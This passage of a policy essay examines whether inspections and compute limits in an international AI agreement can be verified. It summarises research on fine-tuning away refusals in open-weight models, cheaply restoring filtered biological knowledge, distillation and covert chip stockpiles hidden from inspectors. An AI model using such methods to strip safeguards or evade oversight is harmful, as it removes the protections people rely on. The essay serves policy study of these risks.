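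Suppose negotiators had exempted every model scoring below 330 on the index that Raschka used. Inspectors could certify that a laboratory's own model scored 300, but the laboratory could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, and use that instead. The certificate would still be correct, but it would be almost useless for judging what the laboratory could do. An agreement could forbid publishing stronger models in future, but its limits would have to be set above whatever people can already download.

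For deterrence, though, a published model is less dangerous than a secret copy, because every state gets it on the same day, including the one that might otherwise feel threatened. It raises the minimum capability available to every state without giving a cheat a private lead. A rival should care much more about what a state adds to the published model afterwards.

### Removing refusals

Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, such as questions about making a biological weapon. Removing those refusals is the easiest kind of fine-tuning. It adds no knowledge, since the model was already able to answer.

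Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a short round of further training that brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while largely preserving the model's abilities. On one set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer. After it was trained both to comply and to do better at biology, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

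An inspector who gave that test to the released model would have recorded an ability of zero, and a certificate based on that score would be void once someone fine-tuned the refusals away. So a certificate about what a model can do has to rest on tests of a version without refusals. Removing the refusals later doesn't invalidate such a certificate, because the inspectors have already measured the abilities that the refusals hid.

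### Restoring knowledge that the developer withheld

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some models, they first filtered out documents related to biological threats. A program searched every document for suspicious terms, and in the milder version a small AI model then reviewed some of the documents the program had flagged. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did as well as the unfiltered models on other subjects.

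O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times better than the alternatives.

Data filtering does not seem to be a durable basis for exempting a model, because reversing it costs so little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that an attacker who already has suitable training text could reverse the "Deep Ignorance" filter for less than $100 in computing. In their own experiment, they trained models on protein sequences with the viral proteins removed, which made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins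 behave. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was only $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

Developers may be able to make removed knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical documents and then, once every 50 training steps, took a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to restore the model's predictions to normal, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold advantage, up from threefold in their smallest model, so the method may work even better in larger models.

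But even after a twentyfold increase, the attack needs little computation. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training on 2.09 million tokens would take about 13 seconds of an H100's full capacity. The repair was incomplete, because the suppressed model still lagged behind the merely filtered one on medical exam questions at the end of a longer attack. Glarou and Jaggi's results justify testing the method on much bigger models, but it would have to improve enormously before it hindered a state.

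An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. The filtered models in "Deep Ignorance" could still use dangerous information when it was given to them, for example in a search result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this problem as unsolved, because whoever holds the weights can switch off the monitoring that might stop it. A certificate that a model lacks certain knowledge is therefore weak if that knowledge is available in writing.

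### Adding abilities that the model never had

Restoring a missing subject is easy partly because the model already has the general skill to learn it. Improving a model beyond what its developer achieved is harder, and OpenAI's study is the most careful attempt to measure how much harder.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical staff and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory procedures in which it had to find mistakes inserted by another model. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions.

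The model improved on many biology tests, and on a set run by the nonprofit SecureBio it did about as well as o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model. It remained worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. The model barely improved at hacking. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and in simulated company networks it solved nothing without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to general failings, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, which a little more training on hacking doesn't fix. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers concluded fine-tuning had not brought the model to the "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices significant help in creating known threats.

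This is decent evidence against the idea that anyone can turn a harmless model into a dangerous one over a weekend. It is less informative about states, because a state that can build leading models itself doesn't fit the attacker that OpenAI imagined. The study also didn't cover the ability to do AI research, which MAIM's supporters fear most, because OpenAI judged in 2025 that its models were not close to a high level of that ability and that modest fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

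A well-equipped developer can make an existing open-weight model much more capable by training it further. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training the open-weight Kimi K3 much further across hundreds of kinds of task. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the problems and a version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%. Moonshot then removed security-related material from the training of the version it published, which still solved 81%.

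According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), nobody set out to teach the model to hack. The skill came from security material mixed in with general programming data, and it grew steadily with further training. A certificate issued to K3 in the summer, based on its 33% result, would have been badly out of date by October. Because K3's weights are public, any other organization with enough chips and skill could have attempted the same training.

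The two cases can be reconciled by how much training each company added, and of what kind. OpenAI added a little specialist practice to a model that already had extensive general training, and this did little for its hacking ability. Moonshot added a large amount of further general training, which took much more compute and greatly improved hacking ability. If that pattern holds, the fine-tuning that most threatens a certificate also takes the most chips.

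### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation passes on a model's abilities without passing on its weights. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, on the answers. The teacher's file stays where it is and doesn't change, so a seal or hash on it would not reveal the distillation.

Training a model on another model's outputs can work very well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. The same starting model reached only 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it extensively by trial and error.

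Training a model on another model's outputs can also fail to improve it. In their worst-case study, Wallace and colleagues had a forerunner of o3 solve hacking challenges and trained gpt-oss on the successful attempts, but gpt-oss didn't improve. A likely reason is that gpt-oss had already had much of the training that gave the o3 forerunner its advantage, whereas the models DeepSeek trained this way had not. Wallace and colleagues also had only a few hundred challenges to use.

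The defender mostly loses the advantage of size here, because a million answers of a thousand words each make only about 6 gigabytes of text. That is less than a tenth the size of the smaller model in the earlier table and about 1/470 the size of the larger. The answers would also leave as ordinary replies to customers. A developer can limit how much each customer asks and withhold the model's detailed reasoning, but it must still reveal the answers it sells.

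Distillation is better suited to catching up than to pulling ahead, because the student learns from what the teacher can already do. It also requires a capable starting model and chips to train on, and if a laboratory keeps its best model entirely for internal use, outsiders cannot distill it. But distillation is a problem for certificates because a student may, after very little training, acquire abilities that its own inspection did not find.

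### When a modified model counts as a new one

Negotiators would need a rule for when changes to an exempt model end its exemption. European regulators have already written one for a related purpose. The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models legal duties, including documenting the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company modifying someone else's model takes on those duties when the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did.

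For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the line would fall at 10^25. Ten thousand H100s at full capacity would take nearly twelve days to perform that many operations. If the company neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original took, the guidelines instead set the line at a third of a fixed threshold, which is 10^25 operations for models in the Act's highest risk class and 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

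This is attractive as a working rule for certificates because it sets a numerical limit on something inspectors can measure and spares the many small companies that adapt a model to their own business. But it would miss most of the changes described above. The next table compares those changes with the one-third line, taking a model's original training as 100%.

| Experiment | What fine-tuning restored | Share of original training |
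|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to threats | Up to about 0.06% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, largest model | Prediction of viral proteins | 0.25% to 0.4% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, largest model | Prediction of medical text | 0.01% |
| EU guideline for a new provider | | More than 33% |

Even the largest of these repairs would have to be nearly 80 times as large to count as a new model. The guideline is meant to allocate legal duties among companies, so this isn't a flaw, but an arms control agreement could not treat every change below its one-third threshold as harmless.

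The rule would also need to add up successive changes. Otherwise a developer could add 30% more training three times, nearly doubling the total, without crossing the threshold. Applying the rule would also require knowing the compute figures. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score more than doubled, but Moonshot has not disclosed how much compute went into it, so an outsider cannot tell whether the amount was above or below a third of K3's.

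A better rule might make exemptions lapse automatically at the one-third line, as a backstop, and require a new test for any smaller change to a model near the limit. Inspectors could also copy OpenAI's method and test the worst version of a model that a stated budget can produce. They would then certify that nobody spending less than, for example, $5 million could push the model over the limit. Such a certificate would remain valid after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the amount needed to push the model over the limit would gradually fall as training methods improved, and each certificate might cost inspectors millions of dollars to issue.

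### Which certificates survive

Leaks and fine-tuning weaken certificates about models more than other certificates. A finding about the inspected file may stay true forever, but a rival wants to know what the other state can do, and once copies exist the finding is weak evidence of that. It is weakest for a model that inspectors exempted because it lacked certain knowledge, since restoring that knowledge can cost less than $100. It is stronger for a model that falls far short in general ability, because closing that gap takes a developer's resources.

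A facility certificate is more reliable, depending on what it certifies. A stolen copy running elsewhere doesn't make it false. If it certifies only that the datacenter did no large training run, fine-tuning with little compute doesn't make it false either. If it certifies that nobody there altered a model at all, it is close to worthless. The most compute-intensive repair by Maiwald and colleagues took at most 20 hours on one H100, and no audit will find 20 chip-hours missing from the millions a large cluster provides each month.

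Copying or modifying a model doesn't change the number of chips, so certificates for a stock of chips remain valid. They are also relevant to the expensive kind of further training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro. They offer little protection against small-scale use of a copy, because 35 H100s have enough memory to hold a model of Kimi K3's size at one byte per parameter.

A failed inspection result remains valid even after the model file leaks. If inspectors find that a model's abilities exceed the limit, later copying and fine-tuning can only spread those abilities or add to them. A rival can rely on that result for as long as the file exists, whereas a passing result would need to be checked again after every change to the model.

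## How quickly do better algorithms undo a limit on computing power?

A certificate for a stock of chips can stay accurate for years while the chips become more dangerous. Suppose a project able to threaten other states needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut this number sixfold every year. The project would need about 17,000 chips in one year and 2,800 in two. Inspectors could correctly certify that a state had only 50,000 chips, but within a year the certificate would no longer rule out the project. The sixfold rate is a prominent recent estimate, and it could be much too high or too low.

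### How researchers estimate the rate

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. It includes new model designs and better training procedures, and most estimates also count better training data. Researchers cannot measure its rate directly, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in both methods and compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to put old and new models on one scale. A single test is useful only for a short time, since early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests, and estimated a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test such that

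score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and α sets how steeply scores rise on that test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best available model improved by about 0.55 a year.

They then related capability to F, the number of operations used in training:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps when the methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

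e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two Llama generations imply yearly factors of 5 and 4, while the third implies 20, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

Estimates differ partly because they compare different models. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that the rate might be far higher. One critic replies that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations to reach a level that the best methods of the day could have reached with 10^25. If another developer reaches that level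 a year later with 10^24, the apparent gain is a hundredfold, but only a tenfold gain came from better methods. The larger figure still matters to negotiators who base a limit on how much compute the first company used, because they will have set the limit too high from the start.

The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which a new model design saves only about 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but three-quarters in a run of 10^25. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they lacked the data to test anything else. If many improvements work only in large runs, a small secret project would gain less than sixfold a year from better algorithms.

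Finally, Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's answers, because a distilled model's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger one. That makes sense for measurement, but a developer evading a limit could still use distillation. A limit that counts only the distilled model's own training would miss most of the compute that made it capable.

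### What sixfold a year does to a limit

The next table shows how quickly a training run of 10^25 operations becomes unnecessary at different rates of algorithmic improvement. The last column gives the time until a project with 1% of the leaders' compute could build a model as good as today's best.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time for a project with 1% of the compute |
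|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 40-fold | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 1.2 years |

These times assume that the small project gets the same algorithms as the leaders, whether it reads them in a published paper, steals them or discovers them itself. Without those algorithms, it makes no progress.

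In an open race, the leaders keep improving too. By the formula above, a project with equally good methods and 1% of the compute trails them by 0.168 × ln 100, or 0.77 units, about three-quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It could reach today's frontier in 2.6 years and still be well behind. The leaders' progress offers the least protection when an agreement works as intended, because the agreement holds them back. If honest developers stop at today's level, a cheat whose methods keep improving will catch up and then overtake them.

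Freezing compute would slow honest developers too. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would still add about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 when compute grows as well. At the slower rate, a step as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take three and a half years instead of about two.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to guess how much a leading model needs. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capability and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the models below that figure include some that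 advanced the frontier, and many used far less compute.

This is awkward for existing law, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models. Ten thousand H100s at full capacity would take 116 days to perform that many. 机器之心 also reports Kaplan's view that a company might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above the threshold, even if it put no limits on its own research.

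Anthropic has little obvious reason to exaggerate here. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure has a competitive downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also supports lowering the regulatory threshold to 10^25 FLOPs, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most rivals.

But "most" allows for exceptions among the strongest models. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26, he reasons, and newer methods save a factor of three, then repeating it would still take 10^26. The disclosure is strong evidence that a threshold of 10^26 is too high to catch every leading model, but it doesn't establish that the most dangerous models take little computing power to train.

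### DeepSeek-R1 and compute at run time

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. DeepSeek published its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI introduced the first well-known model of this kind. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, one twenty-fifth of the American legal threshold.

Almost two years later, R1 is best understood as an early example of two ordinary developments. One company's method soon spread to another, and a change of method produced a jump in ability that training compute had not predicted. The jump was not enormous. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress if it had extended the existing capability trend.

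Reasoning models weaken training thresholds because much of their advantage comes after pretraining, the main stage of training. Developers measure the result of pretraining by "loss", which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. According to OpenAI figures reported by 机器之心, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both had a loss of 0.904, and o3 had a loss of 0.902. Yet on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively.

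The gain comes partly from OpenAI giving o1 and o3 more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training program rewards success. The rest comes from the models using more compute for each answer. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1 at its highest setting is 0.51 units above GPT-4o. By their formula, a developer would need about 20 times the training compute to gain that much without changing its methods.

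A threshold can count reinforcement learning because it is a form of training. Compute used to answer questions is harder to include because the model already exists by then. By the standard estimate of two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters that reasons for 100,000 tokens performs 2 × 10^16 operations, which an H100 at full capacity could do in about 20 seconds. A million such answers take 2 × 10^22 operations. A training total leaves out this compute, even though the longer reasoning may let the model solve problems that it could not solve in a quick reply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concentrates on pretraining but acknowledges that later agreements may also have to cover reinforcement learning and everyday use.

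A limit on chips constrains long reasoning better than a limit on training does. A developer trains a model once, but long reasoning uses computing power for every answer. A state that wanted thousands of copies of a model to do AI research around the clock would need the hardware to run them. The number of copies matters for MAIM because its supporters fear automated research more than any single answer. But the protection shrinks as methods improve, because each chip can then run more copies or better ones.

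### Is AI speeding up the search for better methods?

A sixfold rate estimated from models released up to 2025 may already be out of date, because AI now does part of the research. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen of the company's staff.

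Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have gained on the combined index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

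METR measured how fast capability grows, not how fast compute requirements fall, but the two are related. If algorithmic progress were twice as fast, two years of gains would arrive in one, and compute requirements would fall thirty-sixfold a year instead of sixfold. A project with 1% of the leaders' compute would then reach today's frontier in 1.3 years instead of 2.6. If progress were 1.4 times as fast, requirements would fall about twelvefold a year and the project would take 1.8 years.

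The assessment's weakness is that outsiders cannot check its best evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

OpenAI's data point the same way, though less clearly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The rise in scores on the combined index has not sped up nearly as much, so the faster fall in loss does not mean that ability is improving seven times faster. OpenAI concedes that it measured the loss on a small amount of text, and the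 philosopher Toby Ord has wondered whether the shape of the curve is an artifact.

The evidence for a speedup is weaker without Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks the speedup is real but grants that the scores of released models could show a single jump, at Mythos, with no other change of pace. METR also gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models, as Bot Mutiny explains.

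Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Lorica cautions that the findings may not apply to more complex work, and inventing a fundamentally new training method is probably more complex.

AI could greatly speed up a company's research by writing code, running experiments and analyzing results, while people still supply the most original ideas. Negotiators would be unwise to assume that people will keep that role, and a limit designed for sixfold progress should still work if progress is twelvefold.

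They might also want some warning when the pace changes. In tests on artificial data, Ho and colleagues' method could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed. On real data, it detected a near doubling in April 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, developers were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly that time. A warning system that uses public scores would also miss models that companies keep private.

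### Do new algorithms need large computers?

If finding better methods takes a lot of compute, a limit on chips would also slow the progress that threatens to undo the limit. There is decent support for that premise. Kaplan plays down the size of individual training runs but calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Davidson's point about scale also supports it. When a method pays off only in large runs, researchers cannot confirm that it works without doing one, so developers confined to small runs may never find out.

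The same idea underlies Dean and Larsen's proposal to cap the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. The cap applies to research as a whole, not to each run. A company with a million H100-equivalents at full capacity could perform about 3 × 10^28 operations a year. If the rules only capped single runs at 10^24 operations, it could still do more than 30,000 runs of that size a year. A threshold for single runs therefore does little to slow the discovery of new methods, but a limit on total chips or on research compute might slow it considerably.

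Davidson doubts that the need for larger runs will slow AI-driven progress much. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic gains every few months, when compute has not grown much, so only a small part of the measured gains would depend on larger runs. METR did not find a bottleneck at Anthropic, which is further evidence against a large slowdown. But Anthropic's compute has been growing, so this finding does not establish what would happen under a cap.

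The harder problem is that a state with little compute can leave the compute-intensive experiments to others and copy the methods that work, since a short explanation may be enough to pass a method on. The need for such experiments therefore protects a limit only if the compliant side stops looking for better methods or keeps them secret.

### Lowering the threshold

The simplest remedy is to cut the limit as methods improve. To keep it tied to the same level of capability, negotiators would have to divide it by six every year. They could write this schedule into the agreement so that they would not have to renegotiate the limit each time.

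A fixed schedule for lowering the limit would almost certainly be wrong. If the limit fell sixfold a year but algorithms improved only threefold, after three years it would be eight times stricter than necessary. If they improved ninefold, it would be more than three times too loose. A falling limit would also affect a growing number of harmless users. Starting from 10^25 operations, it would fall to 1.3 × 10^21 after five years, which one H100 could perform in about two weeks. By then inspectors would have to worry about university departments and small companies, and eventually about hobbyists.

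A single large cut to the threshold only delays the effect of better algorithms. McCandlish's proposal to lower it from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would offset about 15 months of progress if algorithms became six times as efficient each year. That may be enough for his purpose, since companies above the threshold would face safety duties rather than a ban, and legislators could change it again.

Scher and colleagues would set the initial limit much lower. Their draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They reason that nobody knows how large a run would be dangerous and that setting the limit too high would do immense harm. If danger began at 10^26 operations with today's methods, a limit of 10^24 would be a hundred times lower. That margin would last 2.6 years if algorithms became six times more efficient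 each year, and 1.3 years if they became thirty-six times more efficient. The draft therefore allows the parties to change the thresholds later.

The lower threshold is also hard to enforce by counting hardware, because the draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At full capacity, such a cluster would pass 10^22 operations in about a week, although it would need two years to reach 10^24.

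Low limits have major drawbacks. R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both modest models by current standards, each used four or five times as much training compute as the draft would allow. Developers could keep running permitted existing models, but they could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets during inspections and impose losses on industry and financial markets. Tighter limits also create a problem for MAIM, because they make permitted work less valuable and cheating more tempting.

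### Limiting the model's measured ability

Another option is to stop using compute as a stand-in for ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, and that each laboratory wait at every limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms would not loosen such a limit, because it would apply at the same loss however little compute a model needed to reach it.

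Kaplan welcomes the proposal but objects to relying on loss alone, because the limit would miss whatever reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on the combined index against o3's 149, so a limit placed between them would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger. Anthropic is also concerned that laboratories waiting at the limit could spend the time finding better ways to train (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since no customer pays for a low loss. Making a finished product look worse is more expensive, because it either hurts sales or requires a lie that auditors might catch.

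Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, along with measures of how much research AI is doing. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to its staff's. This is probably the best way to keep a limit meaningful at a cooperative company. Against a rival state, it has the same weaknesses as certificates for models, which cover only the files that inspectors see.

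### Forbidding research or publishing it

The remaining remedies would control the methods themselves. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, citing existing state restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. If the ban worked, the thresholds would stop eroding and could be set higher, which would spare many ordinary users.

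A ban on research into better algorithms would be much harder to check than a limit on chips, because researchers can work out an idea on paper and first test it on a few unmonitored chips. Inspectors could more easily detect work on methods whose benefits appear only in large training runs, since those runs would be visible. The ban would also restrict what scientists may study and say, including some who work on safety. It would be hard to decide which research to ban, because more efficient training methods are useful for harmless models too. If a state broke the ban successfully, its rivals might not find out how much the limit on chips had weakened, because they would have stopped doing the research needed to measure it.

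Plan A takes almost the opposite approach, with near-total openness about research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this openness would make rules far easier to enforce. Outside experts, including those at competing companies, could see directly what a laboratory was doing and object in time, so the rules would not have to anticipate every loophole. At present, evaluators must justify each question they ask, and companies can redact the answers. Publication would also give negotiators a much better estimate of the rate of progress, and so a sounder basis for lowering the limits.

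Cotra concedes that this would take away much of the United States' lead and would mean forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets. She expects the world to settle for something more limited that relies on outside auditors.

Publication would also give every new method to a state with hidden chips. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures therefore undermine Plan A, which depends on inspectors monitoring every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of published research. A reply in the same discussion concludes more narrowly that a pause could not last as long as the plan's designers hoped. That seems right if the monitoring is otherwise good. With full publication, a secret project with 1% of the leaders' compute would get the latest methods without having to find them, and the times in the table above would apply to it directly.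 Under a research ban, it would have to find those methods itself with that compute. This would probably take much longer, but if it succeeded, nobody else would know that the limit had failed.

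## Can cheating be found in time to stop it?

A secret project endangers its rivals only if it finishes before they can stop it. They have to detect the violation, decide how to react and then carry out the reaction, and all of that has to fit inside the breakout time:

detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time.

Daley describes a failure in which inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has trained and copied the model, and so provide "information, not a warning". Sabotage could still wreck the datacenter, but the copies would survive. He therefore wants chips that report on each run while it is under way, a quick procedure for challenging anything suspicious, and graded penalties, such as extra inspections or a loss of access to the other country's market.

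### How long a forbidden run takes

Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so the next table shows how long runs of three sizes would take at 40% of the chips' full capacity.

| H100-equivalents | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |

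Suppose inspectors need a week to notice a run, the rival government needs two weeks to decide, and its saboteurs need another week to act. After those 28 days, a run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips would still have more than eight months left. On 100,000 chips it would have one day left, and on 500,000 chips it would have finished three weeks before the attack.

Breakout would take more than one finished training run. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a secret model of that size might be no better than products already on sale. A capability that could decide a contest between great powers would probably take much more research and many more runs. But a rival that failed to detect the first run could easily miss the later ones too.

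The best time to catch a project with half a million chips is before it starts training. Diverting the chips, moving them, installing them and connecting them to power probably takes months and involves far more people than the six-day training run.

### What a hidden project could gather

The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project's supplement to Plan A on covert projects, meaning AI development on hardware or at sites hidden from inspectors. The supplement estimates how many chips China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, assuming that China started a year before the deal and that both governments were competent. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, and the median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

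In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo describes a case his team worked through in detail, a hypothetical Chinese project underneath a hydroelectric power station. They calculated how much power it would need, how smuggled chips would reach it and how fast its research would go. The project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million. About half of the world's chips are used for AI research, so legal research has 200 times as much computing power as the project. The project is only a third of the size of the median estimate, apparently because the median does not yet allow for detection, and a bigger hoard would give American intelligence more to find.

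The diversion is a much larger share of China's chips than of the world's. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, Plan A puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 8% before the deal. That is 16 million of the 200 million chips, so in the median case China hides more than 9% of its own. Astral Codex Ten expects Washington to be confident of monitoring at least 98.5% of China's chips. The other 1.5% would be 240,000 chips, near the bottom of the supplement's range. Either the supplement and Astral Codex Ten measure their percentages against different totals, or they differ sixfold on the size of the hidden stock.

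A hidden stock matters less if using it takes a long time. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's calculation that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, inspectors could take years to find the stock and still be in time.

In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team gives a secret project around a 10% chance of building AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also struggle to use legal models for its research, because inspectors would be watching how people used them. The same person puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then at about 50%, so on these figures that is a greater risk to the plan than secret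 cheating.

All of these numbers are uncertain. In a post suggesting further work on *Plan A*, the team writes that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still substantially uncertain. One reader asked whether a secret project might find a radically more efficient design, perhaps one modeled on the brain. The team replied that sudden leaps that work with little computing power have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success.

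Kokotajlo adds that anyone who fears small hidden projects should be even more afraid of having no agreement. If a project with 100,000 chips in a basement could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could probably do it in months. This is a good argument for some kind of agreement, but it also means that inspectors would have less than two years to find such a project.

The AI Futures Project concludes that a covert project would not be worth attempting, because the chance that it would both stay hidden and progress fast enough is below 10%. A reader of its blog objects that China might cheat anyway, because a deal that slows the United States is already a gain. Even if the chance of success is 10%, the chance of punishment is less than 90%, because some projects would stay hidden but be too slow to matter. Such a project would cost the cheating country little beyond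 the chips and electricity, and would leave it with a working laboratory if the deal collapsed.

### Would anyone notice the missing chips?

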